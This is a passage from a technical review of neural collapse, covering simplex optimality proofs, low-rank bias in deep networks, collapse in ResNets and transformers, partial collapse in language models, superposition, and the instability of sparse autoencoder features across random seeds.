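Margins require long vectors, which the penalties make costly. Writing $\bar w$ for the average of the weight vectors, the definition of $m$ gives $\sum_c\langle w_c-\bar w,\mu_c\rangle=(C-1)m$. For any two vectors $u$ and $v$ and positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, we have $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|u\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2\ge\sqrt{\alpha\beta}\,\langle u,v\rangle$. Applying this to each class shows that the two penalties together cost at least $(C-1)sm$, where $s=\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. The whole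 objective is therefore at least

$$\log\big(1+(C-1)e^{-m}\big)+(C-1)\,s\,m .$$

An arrangement reaches this bound only if the weight vectors sum to zero, each class mean is the same multiple of its weight vector (NC3), and all margins are equal. Given NC3, equal margins mean that $\|w_c\|^2-\langle w_j,w_c\rangle$ is the same for every pair of classes $c \neq j$. Swapping $c$ and $j$ doesn't change the inner product, so all the weight vectors must have the same length, and then all the inner products must be equal too. Vectors of equal length that sum to zero and have equal angles between them form a simplex.

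Setting the derivative of the bound to zero shows that, at the best value of $m$, the network gives each wrong class a probability of exactly $s$. With ten classes and $s=0.01$, the correct class gets 91%. If $s$ is $1/C$ or more, the penalties outweigh any gain from fitting the labels, and all weights and features shrink to zero.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves the result the same way, by finding a lower bound and the conditions for reaching it. It proves that every global minimum is a simplex if the classes are equal in size and there are at least as many features as classes.

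That alone wouldn't guarantee that training finds a global minimum, because the objective is not convex in $W$ and $H$ together. But a second theorem shows that when there are more features than classes, the objective curves downward in some direction at every point where the gradient is zero, except at the global minima. The proof builds this direction from directions in feature space that have no effect on the scores, which exist because there are more features than classes. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes points with such a downward direction, so in this model it ends at a simplex.

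The paper concludes that collapse doesn't depend on the choice of optimiser, and its ResNet18 networks collapsed with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS. This conclusion doesn't extend to AdamW, because its separate weight-decay step doesn't follow the gradient of the penalised objective in the theorem.

### Deeper models prefer fewer dimensions

The unconstrained features model keeps only the network's last weight matrix. Researchers have extended it by keeping the last $L$ weight matrices and treating only the features that enter the first of these as free. The original model is the case $L=1$. For larger $L$, the simplex is often not optimal.

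The reason is the advantage of low-rank matrices in deep stacks, which shows up here in the penalty. Suppose $K$ matrices, counting the free features as one of them, multiply to give $X$, and each has a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times its squared size. The smallest possible total penalty is

$$\frac{K\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^{2/K},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $X$. For two matrices this is $\lambda$ times the sum of the singular values, so nine directions of strength 1 cost the same as one direction of strength 9. For four matrices, the nine directions cost $18\lambda$ and the single one costs $6\lambda$. As $K$ grows, the sum approaches a count of the non-zero singular values, which is the rank of $X$. A simplex of ten classes needs nine equal singular values, which makes it expensive in a deep stack.

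In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that this can make collapse suboptimal. They assumed squared-error loss, classes of equal size, ReLU between the layers, no offsets, a penalty on every matrix, and layers at least as wide as the number of classes. Without offsets, the collapsed solution has perpendicular class means, which span $C$ dimensions. A lower-rank solution has a smaller loss whenever $L\ge4$ and $C\ge6$, or $L=3$ and $C\ge10$.

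For ten classes, their solution can be built from five points. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, so each class gets its own pair. In the intermediate layers, a class mean is non-zero only in the two coordinates of its pair, so all ten means fit in five dimensions. In the last hidden layer, each neuron subtracts two of the five coordinates and adds the other three. The result is negative for the class whose pair is the two subtracted coordinates, zero for classes whose pairs contain just one of them, and positive for the three classes whose pairs contain neither. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only for those three. Together, the ten possible neurons of this kind restore all ten dimensions, which lets the classifier fit the labels.

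Gradient descent finds such solutions. Súkeník and colleagues attached a stack of four fully connected layers to a ResNet20 and trained it on CIFAR-10, penalising only the stack and its input features. The class means in the intermediate layers had rank 5 or 6 instead of 10, and the training loss was lower than that of the collapsed solution. With ordinary weight decay on all parameters and a stack of five layers, the rank in the third layer was 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. These last runs used weight decay of 0.08 and 0.04, 160 and 80 times the value that Papyan and colleagues used for most datasets. On CIFAR-10, the rank dropped only when weight decay was high.

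In all these experiments, the features still gathered at their class means. Súkeník and colleagues proved that NC1 remains optimal in the last hidden layer at any depth. The averaging argument above doesn't work here, because the ReLU layers make the loss non-convex in the free features, so they argued by contradiction. If two examples of a class had different last-layer features at an optimum, giving both examples the features of either one would also be optimal with the same weights. But no single set of last-layer weights can satisfy the optimality conditions for both replacements. Depth therefore undermines the regular arrangement of the classes but not the loss of variation within them, which matters more for the question of discarded information.

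In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy loss. With linear layers at least as wide as the number of classes, the simplex is not optimal if $L\ge3$ and $C\ge4$, or if $L=2$ and $C\ge6$. With ReLU layers, they proved the same for $L\ge5$ and $C\ge10$, and for $L=4$ and $C>16$. The ReLU proof needs an extra assumption about how the ReLU changes the overall average of the features relative to the differences between classes. This assumption held in their experiments.

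Their counterexample divides ten classes into five pairs and gives each pair its own axis, perpendicular to the others, with one class at each end. Classes on different axes are 90 degrees apart instead of the simplex's 96, but the arrangement needs only five dimensions instead of nine. In a deep stack, the lower penalty outweighs the slightly smaller angles. Very deep stacks can use even fewer dimensions, since any number of classes fit on a circle, which needs only two. If the penalty is weak enough, all but two of the best solution's singular values shrink exponentially with depth, relative to the solution's overall size.

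### Why training still finds collapse

Garrod and Keating agreed with Súkeník and colleagues that the simplex is not the best solution in these models, and asked why training still reaches it so often. For linear layers, they proved that when weight decay is small, some collapsed solutions have no direction of downward curvature, so gradient descent can settle there even though better solutions exist. In the model with $L=1$, by contrast, every suboptimal stationary point has a direction of downward curvature.

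They also compared how many settings of the weights produce each solution, by counting the dimensions of the set of weights that give the same scores. In narrow networks, this set has fewer dimensions for the simplex than for a solution of rank $r$. As the layers get wider, the ratio of the simplex's dimensions to the other solution's rises toward $(C-1)/r$, which is 1.8 for the five-pair arrangement. In wide networks, the simplex therefore has the larger set. In experiments with the model, collapse became more likely as the width grew and as weight decay shrank.

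This explanation is still heuristic. A larger set of solutions doesn't necessarily attract more training runs, and Garrod and Keating left a proof of that connection to future work. They also did not analyse the effect of the optimiser or the starting weights. Their account is consistent with collapse being common in standard image classifiers, which are wide and use light weight decay.

### Residual networks and transformers

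The low-rank results concern plain stacks, where each layer replaces its input. In a residual network, or ResNet, skip connections preserve the input, so each block of layers only adds a change to it. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that skip connections remove the conflict between depth and collapse. The theorem covers the whole network, with real inputs, and also applies to transformers, the architecture of most language models.

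An example with a single number shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a network must multiply its input by $e\approx2.718$ using $L$ residual blocks, each of which has weight $x$ and multiplies by $1+x$. Setting $x=1/L$ is enough, because $(1+1/L)^L$ approaches $e$ as $L$ grows. The squared weights then add up to $L\times(1/L)^2=1/L$, which is 0.1 for 10 blocks and 0.01 for 100. The total doesn't shrink this way in a plain stack, because each layer needs a weight of about 1 just to pass its input along.

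The same holds for whole training sets. The proof divides the blocks into groups, one for each training example, and each group moves its example along a smooth path to the desired position. As the number of blocks grows, the total penalty for these movements approaches zero. Only the penalty on the last layer's weights then remains noticeable, as in a version of the unconstrained features model with features of fixed length.

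The theorem assumes that the network has LayerNorm, a step that gives every feature vector the same length and an average entry of zero. It also assumes that classes are of equal size, that the loss is cross-entropy or squared error, and that the biases and the first layer carry no penalty. For ResNets, all training inputs must be distinct. For transformers, identical contexts must have identical labels, which rules out language-model pretraining, where the same context can have many continuations. Under these assumptions, all global minima are approximately collapsed, and their distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

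This version of the theorem applies to blocks with a single linear layer and fixed weight decay. Standard ResNets and transformers have two linear layers per block. In the one-number example, each block then multiplies by $1+x^2$, so $x$ must be about $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the sum of the squared weights no longer goes to zero as $L$ grows. Súkeník and colleagues recover collapse in this case by using weaker weight decay in deeper networks for every layer except the last. They also give a dataset for which collapse fails under fixed weight decay.

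They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on image datasets and film reviews, and the collapse statistics improved with depth. The theorem describes only the best possible solutions of very deep networks, so these experiments are the evidence that networks trained by gradient descent show the same trend at ordinary depths.

### Proofs that include the inputs

Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, criticised the unconstrained features model because it can't explain how collapse depends on the data, and analysed small ReLU networks with actual inputs. They kept a penalty on the last-layer features instead of the usual weight decay, so the weights that produce those features were not penalised.

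In a network with one hidden layer, ReLU features cannot be negative, and the optimal collapsed means are perpendicular, so each neuron responds to only one class. Collapse therefore requires, for each class, a direction $\beta$ such that $\langle\beta,x\rangle=1$ for every training input in the class and $\langle\beta,x\rangle\le0$ for every other training input. Whether such directions exist depends on the data, and widening the network doesn't help. The network cannot collapse if flat boundaries cannot separate the classes in the input, and it always can if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples. Between these extremes, Hong and Ling found that when classes form Gaussian clusters, collapse is easier if the clusters are tight compared with the distances between them.

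Adding another hidden layer removes most of these restrictions. If no two inputs are parallel and the first layer is wide enough, even random weights in that layer make its outputs linearly independent, and the rest of the network can collapse them. This supports assuming free features when a network is deep and wide enough.

The same paper shows that collapse can coexist with poor generalisation. In its example, two classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples, a network can always learn a direction along which all training examples of a class have the same value. This agreement comes partly from the noise in those examples, which new examples don't share. Hong and Ling proved that when $\sigma$ is large compared with the length of $\mu$, any collapsed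 classifier with two hidden neurons has a test error close to 50%. With low noise, some collapsed classifiers have almost no test error.

In the high-noise case, even the best possible classifier makes many errors. For data of this kind, that classifier checks which side of the midpoint an input lies on along $\mu$, and if $\sigma$ is five times the length of $\mu$, it is wrong 42% of the time. The theorem therefore proves that collapse does not guarantee good generalisation, but it gives little reason to think that collapse makes generalisation worse.

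Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved a more positive result in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*. Their network has three layers, an infinitely wide first layer followed by two linear layers, and is trained with squared-error loss, weight decay and a small amount of random noise. They proved that the network approximately satisfies NC1 wherever both the training loss and the gradient are small. Fitting the labels determines the part of each feature vector that affects the scores, and weight decay shrinks the part that doesn't, so the features depend almost entirely on the label.

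They then proved that gradient descent with very small steps reaches such points, given a smooth activation function and suitable inputs. If flat boundaries separate the classes with a clear gap, a two-stage version of training achieves both NC1 and a test error that approaches zero as the training set grows. The result covers only NC1, and Wu and Mondelli note that collapse does not guarantee a small test error.

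Weight decay isn't always necessary. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained without it from very small starting weights. The paper assumes that the angle between any two inputs is less than 90 degrees if they belong to the same class and more than 90 degrees if they don't, along with further conditions on the data and the starting weights. Early in training, each active neuron turns toward the inputs of one class. The features of each class end up on a single line, perpendicular to the lines of the other classes. This result is weaker than NC1 because the features' lengths still vary with the input, so they don't shrink to a point and the last layer keeps some of the differences between images of the same class.

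### Two networks with the same simplex

The objective of the unconstrained features model depends on labels, features and classifier weights, but not on images. Minimizing it therefore gives optimal features only for the training examples. A real network also assigns features to every other possible image, and many different networks assign the same features to the training examples.

Suppose every training photograph shows either a car with visible wheels and headlights or a boat with neither. Let $a$ be $1$ if wheels are visible and $-1$ otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for headlights. One network computes the features $h=a\,v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector, so it detects only wheels. A second computes $h=b\,v$ and detects only headlights. A third computes $h=\max(a,b)\,v$ and responds to either cue. All three use the same classifier, with weights along $v$ for "car" and along $-v$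 for "boat".

| Photograph | Wheel detector | Headlight detector | Detector of either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training car, both cues visible | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Training boat, neither visible | $-v$ | $-v$ | $-v$ |
| New car, headlights hidden | $v$ | $-v$ | $v$ |
| New car, wheels hidden | $-v$ | $v$ | $v$ |

On the training set, the three networks have identical features, and the two class means point in opposite directions, as a simplex of two classes requires. With the right lengths for $v$ and the weights, all three reach the global minimum of the unconstrained features model. But the wheel detector classifies a car with hidden wheels as a boat, and the headlight detector makes the same mistake when the headlights are hidden.

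The NC1, NC2 and NC3 statistics are zero for all three networks. The NC4 statistic, which uses test images, is also zero, because the features of every new car fall exactly on one of the two class means and the classifier picks that class, which is sometimes wrong. The same construction works for ten classes if each has two cues of its own, since a network can use either set of cues to map each class to its corner of the simplex.

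Including the inputs doesn't always determine which cues a network uses. In the theorem for ResNets, the first layer carries no penalty, so a network could discard the headlights there without adding to the total penalty. The remaining blocks could then move the representations of cars and boats into place with a penalty that approaches zero as depth grows. A wheel detector and a headlight detector can therefore both get arbitrarily close to the optimum if they are deep enough.

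The choice depends on details that the unconstrained features model leaves out, such as how large the feature extractor's weights must be to detect each cue, and which cue training picks up first. We can work out these details for the shallow networks of Min and colleagues. If the inputs are the two numbers $(a,b)$, every training car is $(1,1)$ and every training boat is $(-1,-1)$. Gradient descent changes a neuron's input weights only along the direction of the training inputs, so weights that start very small end up equal for wheels and headlights. The network keeps both cues, although either would be enough. If the headlights gave a signal three times as strong, they would get three times the weight.

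Keeping both cues doesn't make this network robust, though. With equal weights, a car that shows only its wheels has the input $(1,-1)$, so the two cues cancel and the network's output favours neither car nor boat. The result applies only to a single hidden layer without weight decay, and weight decay in deeper networks can favour sparser solutions.

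## Measurements of language models

A language model is a classifier that takes a piece of text, the context, and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its final linear layer has one weight vector per token, so each token is a class. The training examples of the class "dog" are all the contexts followed by "dog", and under full neural collapse they would all have the same last-layer features.

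### Why a simplex is out of reach

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) name four conditions for collapse that language modelling breaks. The vocabulary is too large for the feature dimension, since the models in their study had 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 feature dimensions. Token frequencies are very unequal. Their training text averaged 16,000 examples per token, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Training usually stops after a few epochs, long before the loss gets close to zero. Finally, a context may have several valid continuations.

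This last condition matters most for NC1. Over half of the stories in their training text begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those cases. A network computes the same features whenever it is given the same context, so one feature vector belongs both to the class "comma" and to other classes. It can't lie at the mean of each class, as NC1 requires, unless the means coincide. The loss also can't approach zero, because even the best prediction, which gives the comma a probability of 75%, leaves an average loss of at least 0.56 at that position.

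Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, build on a 2024 result by Zhao and other co-authors about what replaces the simplex when contexts have several continuations. That result uses the unconstrained features model with a vanishing penalty and at least as many dimensions as tokens. The features then depend on a table with one column per context and one row for each of the $V$ tokens. If $k$ different tokens can follow a context, its column holds $1-k/V$ for those tokens and $-k/V$ for the rest. For two contexts with $k$ and $k'$ continuations, $s$ of them shared, the inner product of the columns is

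$$s-\frac{kk'}{V}.$$

Contexts that share continuations therefore have similar columns, and their features also become similar. If every context has exactly one continuation, the formula gives a cosine of $-1/(V-1)$ between contexts with different continuations, as in the simplex of neural collapse.

In a small dataset that Zhao and Thrampoulidis built from sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", the strongest pattern in this table separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A related analysis with squared-error loss predicts that the model learns the stronger patterns first. The table only approximates the exact solution, and the proof that the two agree covers symmetric cases. Still, the table shows how the labels alone can arrange a language model's features by meaning.

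### Partial collapse in small models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated from a vocabulary of about 1,500 words. They varied the feature dimension from 64 to 1,024 and the number of layers from 1 to 12, and trained the models for 1, 3 or 10 epochs with weak or strong weight decay.

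None of the models collapsed, but several statistics moved in that direction as models grew and trained for longer. The variation within classes shrank, more with width than with depth, and the lengths of the class means became more equal. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but the cosines varied more from pair to pair in larger models. A looser measure of how evenly the means spread over a sphere improved more consistently. The weight vectors did not line up with their class means as models grew, so NC3 failed. Larger and longer-trained models agreed more often with the nearest-class-mean rule. Most of these trends accompanied lower loss on held-out text.

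The NC1 trend partly depends on the choice of statistic. For each pair of classes, Wu and Papyan divided the variance within the classes by the fourth power of the distance between their means, rather than the usual square, to give more weight to pairs that are easy to confuse. Doubling the length of every feature vector multiplies the variance by 4 and the fourth power of the distance by 16, so their statistic falls to a quarter of its value even though the classes overlap as much as before. Class means did get longer in their wider and longer-trained models.

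In an earlier version of his study, Abrahao used a measure with the same exponent and found that variation within classes fell 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model in one family. The difference in feature dimensions accounted for a factor of 64 of that drop. With the usual measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

Wu and Papyan also ran an experiment that avoids comparing models of different widths. They trained 21 copies of the same two-layer model for a single epoch, changing only the order of the training data, and tested whether the collapse statistics correlated with held-out loss. The even spread of the class means and the agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule each accounted for about 49% of the variation in loss, and the alignment of weights with means for 32%. Variation within classes accounted for 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485. Wu and Papyan count that as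 significant, but they tested seven statistics, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. So the evidence linking lower loss to reduced variation within classes is weaker than the evidence linking it to the arrangement of the class means.

### Where the variance lies

Abrahao measured how much of the variation in a language model's features has anything to do with the next token. He took 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, recorded their features in the layer before the last on ordinary text, and grouped the contexts by the token that followed. He then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories by clustering their class means. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

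| Part of the variance | What varies | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within tokens | contexts followed by the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Between tokens of a category | class means around their category's average | 4–13% | 4% |
| Between categories | category averages around the overall average | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its category averages lie almost on a single line. In the other models, the shares stayed within these ranges even though the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The shares also changed little in eight models when he raised the number of tokens covered from about 500 to about 25,000.

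In these language models, the variance within classes is about 4 to 10 times the variance between classes. For comparison, Rupa counted an image classifier as collapsed when the variance within classes fell below 1% of the variance between them.

This variation can help a model predict the next token. The final layer computes its probabilities from the features alone, so contexts with identical features get identical predictions. "She took her puppy to the ..." and "He drove his car to the ..." may both end in "garage", but their other likely endings differ, so a model that predicts those well has to give the two contexts different features. Variation among contexts that share a next token therefore isn't evidence that language models keep redundant features, since much of it may serve the training task.

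### The information floor

Abrahao makes a related argument at the level of categories. Consider a category of two tokens, "he" and "she", and let $q$ be the probability the model gives "he" if the next token is one of the two. For $q$ to depend on the context, the difference between the two tokens' scores must vary, and so must the features that produce it. Abrahao proved that

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\; I .$$

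Here $D$ is the variance of the features within the category, $\bar q$ is the average of $q$, and $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two weight vectors. The mutual information between context and choice, $I$, measures how much the context reduces the model's uncertainty about which of the two tokens comes next.

The proof has three steps. First, $I$ is at most the variance of $q$ divided by $\bar q(1-\bar q)$. Next, the logistic function that turns the score difference into $q$ has a slope of at most $1/4$, so the variance of $q$ is at most one sixteenth of the variance of the score difference. Finally, the variance of the score difference is at most $R^2D$.

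Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then $I$ is about 0.37 and the floor is $1.5/R^2$. The score difference is 2.2 in the first half and −2.2 in the second, a variance of 4.8, so the features need a variance of at least $4.8/R^2$, about three times the floor. If the context made no difference to the choice, $I$ and the floor would both be zero.

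Abrahao proved only this binary case. He conjectures a similar bound for larger categories, but with about 500 tokens its constant would be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller, too small for practical use.

In each of four language models, Abrahao sorted the tokens into categories in four ways, three by clustering and one by part of speech. In all 16 combinations of model and sorting method, class means were further apart in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. The rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.85 when there were more than ten categories, and weaker with ten. The dependence on context measured in one model also predicted the spread of class means in another, in all 12 ordered pairs of models.

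He also tested 286 pairs of tokens directly. The inequality held for every pair, as the theorem guarantees, but the variance of the score difference was typically 21 times the lower bound. More informatively, the variance rose with the information, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The floor doesn't explain the largest share in the table, though, because it applies to all variation within a category, including the distance between the class means of "he" and "she". A model could collapse all the contexts of "he" to one point and all those of "she" to another and still satisfy the floor. In Abrahao's data, the total variance within a category showed no consistent relationship with the information. Abrahao interprets the variance within tokens as stored context, which is plausible for the reason given above, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

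### Meaning that appears early and fades

Long contexts almost never repeat in a training text, so most have only one observed continuation. In that case the theory predicts a simplex, in which "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "Tuesday". Yet language models learn which words are alike. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this discrepancy using artificial languages in which every context has exactly one correct label.

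The simplest language has two colours (red and blue) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), which combine into eight labels. Each input has three tokens: an identification number, a colour variant such as "dark red" and a shape variant such as "small circle". The correct output for "768, dark red, small circle" is the single label "red circle". Each of the 800 training examples has a different number, so no context repeats. The model never receives the plain words "red" or "circle" as input, and the labels don't show that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

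They trained transformers of various depths and widths on this language for 10,000 epochs. At intervals, they computed the inner products between the last-layer features of all 800 examples and correlated them with two idealised tables. The first gives the number of attributes each pair of examples shares, which can be zero, one or two. The second represents the simplex and has a 1 for each pair with the same label and a 0 for every other pair.

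By epoch 30, the features of the largest model closely matched the shared attributes, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. The features of red circles were closer to those of red squares and blue circles than to those of blue squares. Later this structure weakened and the features moved toward a simplex. The largest models showed the strongest early structure and later moved furthest toward a simplex, so the early structure was not caused by too few dimensions.

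The two idealised tables resemble each other because examples with the same label also share both attributes. With 100 examples per label, the tables correlate at 0.71, so a perfect simplex would still score 0.71 against the table of shared attributes. It therefore matters that the early pattern also appeared with all same-label pairs excluded.

They found a similar sequence in two more complex languages. In one, the categories of the subject and verb determined the category of the object. In the other, a tree-shaped grammar determined which earlier token mattered, and some of the early structure remained at the end, especially in narrow models.

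A much simpler model, which adds up one vector per token and scales the sum to length one, goes through the same two stages. The first training step moves the vector for "dark red" toward the average weight vector of all the red labels. Every example that contains "dark red" moves with it, and the other shades of red move in much the same direction, so the red examples come together before the model has learned to tell them apart. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis proved that the first step favours shared attributes under certain starting conditions, and that the global minimum is a simplex. Without the scaling, the model ends with features arranged by meaning instead.

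Colour can still be read from the later simplex. Its corners are in general position, so a linear probe can separate any group of them from the rest, including the four red labels from the four blue ones. But the network loses a common direction for "red". If a probe learns colour from circles and squares only, by subtracting the blue class means from the red ones, the resulting direction in a perfect simplex has an inner product of exactly zero with "red triangle" and "blue triangle". The probe therefore can't tell them apart, though it could with the early features. The network needs both colour and shape to compute the label, so the experiment doesn't test whether a redundant cue would survive.

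### A partial return in real models

Abrahao used saved checkpoints to track the share of variance between broad categories during the training of real models. In the Pythia models, this share started at about 3% and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps. It then fell to around 6%, and in four of six model sizes it rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The one-billion-parameter model was an exception, with its share declining after the peak and ending below 5%.

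He then repeated the measurement on OLMo-2, a model from another family, and the results met three of the four criteria fixed in advance. The share was 20% after about one billion tokens of training, 8% after 21 billion, 12% after 1.3 trillion and 11% after 4 trillion.

Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the features of the final checkpoint, which could have favoured late checkpoints. But the share also fell and partly recovered in OLMo-2 when he used parts of speech as the categories instead, which don't depend on the model.

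He takes this as evidence against extrapolating from the artificial languages, where the structure fades permanently. But the two results are compatible because the training is so different. The models of artificial languages were trained on the same 800 examples 10,000 times, while language models train mostly on new text and stop when their loss is still far from zero. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis do not settle what happens with new text, and they note that short contexts do repeat with different continuations.

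The measurements differ as well. The share of variance that lies between categories can fall because other variance has grown. If the variance between categories stays at 1 while the total rises from 5 to 16, the share drops from 20% to about 6%, even though the categories have kept their arrangement. Abrahao's data show that category structure doesn't steadily decline in real training, but not what would happen if a language model were trained to zero loss.

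### More features than dimensions

A network with 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular feature directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can store more features than this by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. Their model compresses $n$ input features into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W$ and then tries to recover them:

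$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each input feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call the features sparse when $S$ is high. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and $S=0$, the trained model stored only the two most important features. At $S=0.8$, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At $S=0.9$, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

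Two features stored in one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, show why rarity helps. If only the first is present, with value 0.6, then $h=0.6$. The model recovers 0.6 for the first feature, and the ReLU turns the −0.6 for the second into zero, so both values are correct. If both are present, with values 0.6 and 0.5, they nearly cancel and the model recovers 0.1 and 0. At $S=0.9$, exactly one of the two features is present in 18% of inputs and both in only 1%, so the benefit of storing the second feature outweighs the occasional error.

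"Sparse" here refers to how often features occur in the data, not how many features a network keeps. In this model, the network keeps more features when the data are sparser.

Even with sparse data, a network may not keep every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a more recent study of the same toy model with equally important features, distinguishes a partial phase from a full one. In the partial phase, the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. The optimal phase depends on the data and the network's width.

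Features in superposition can form simplexes, such as pairs of opposite directions, triangles and tetrahedrons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that when a toy model uses all its capacity, its features divide into groups that each form a tight frame, an evenly balanced arrangement of which the simplex is one example. Neural collapse also produces a simplex, but its corners stand for classes, only one of which is correct for each training image, whereas features in superposition can occur together.

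The toy model also has a different objective from a classifier. Its loss rewards the recovery of every input feature, whereas a classifier that already recognises cars by their wheels gets no such reward for storing the headlights. The input features in these experiments are independent, so none is redundant. Superposition removes the argument that a network must discard redundant features because it would run out of dimensions, but it doesn't show that classifiers keep them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

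### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, researchers can't identify them by looking at individual neurons. They try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a list that is usually much longer than the number of dimensions. Researchers then treat each direction as a feature of the original network.

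Sparse autoencoders are an unreliable way to count a network's features, because the features they find depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the seed. With 131,000 directions for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

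The share of autoencoder features that have a match across seeds depends heavily on the autoencoder and on what counts as a match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reported that in one set of autoencoders, 91.8% of features had a match with 512 directions, but 54.5% with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. It found matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of features.

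The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even the smallest sample gave reconstructions nearly as good as the full data, so good reconstruction does not show that the features are reproducible.

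Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other runs contained a match for each feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did much more harm.

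The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. This is possible because different sets of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but not the individual features in the plane. This result makes the explanation credible but does not prove that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

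Some of the stable features may only reproduce individual neurons of the original network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. In most of the configurations tested, more than half of the features that recurred across seeds corresponded to single neurons. A transcoder with a million features yielded only 22,000 stable ones. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each counts twice, once for positive and once for negative activation.

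Features with similar directions can have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image network and, separately, removed its best match in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the network's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions.

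All these experiments refit an autoencoder to one fixed network. Similarities or differences between the autoencoders therefore don't show whether separately trained networks keep the same features.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models trained separately from scratch. One is an ordinary ("dense") model and the other is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The study used a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features for both models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. It classed 18,940 features as shared because their directions had similar lengths in the two models, and classed others as specific to one model. It also found that crosscoders trained with the standard objective overestimate how much two such models share.

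The two models have different architectures, so something other than the random starting point could cause their differences. A crosscoder may also depend on its own seed, as other sparse autoencoders do. To attribute a difference to the networks, researchers would have to show that it is larger than the difference between two crosscoders fitted to the same pair of models.

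## Sparsity and duplicated neurons inside one network

Sparse autoencoders give only indirect evidence of what a network has kept, but researchers can also change the training procedure and measure the effect on neurons directly. In such experiments, training with large steps leaves only a few distinct neurons active for each input. This seems to conflict with a second finding, that wide layers trained with weight decay hold several copies of the same information.

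### Large steps and noisy gradients

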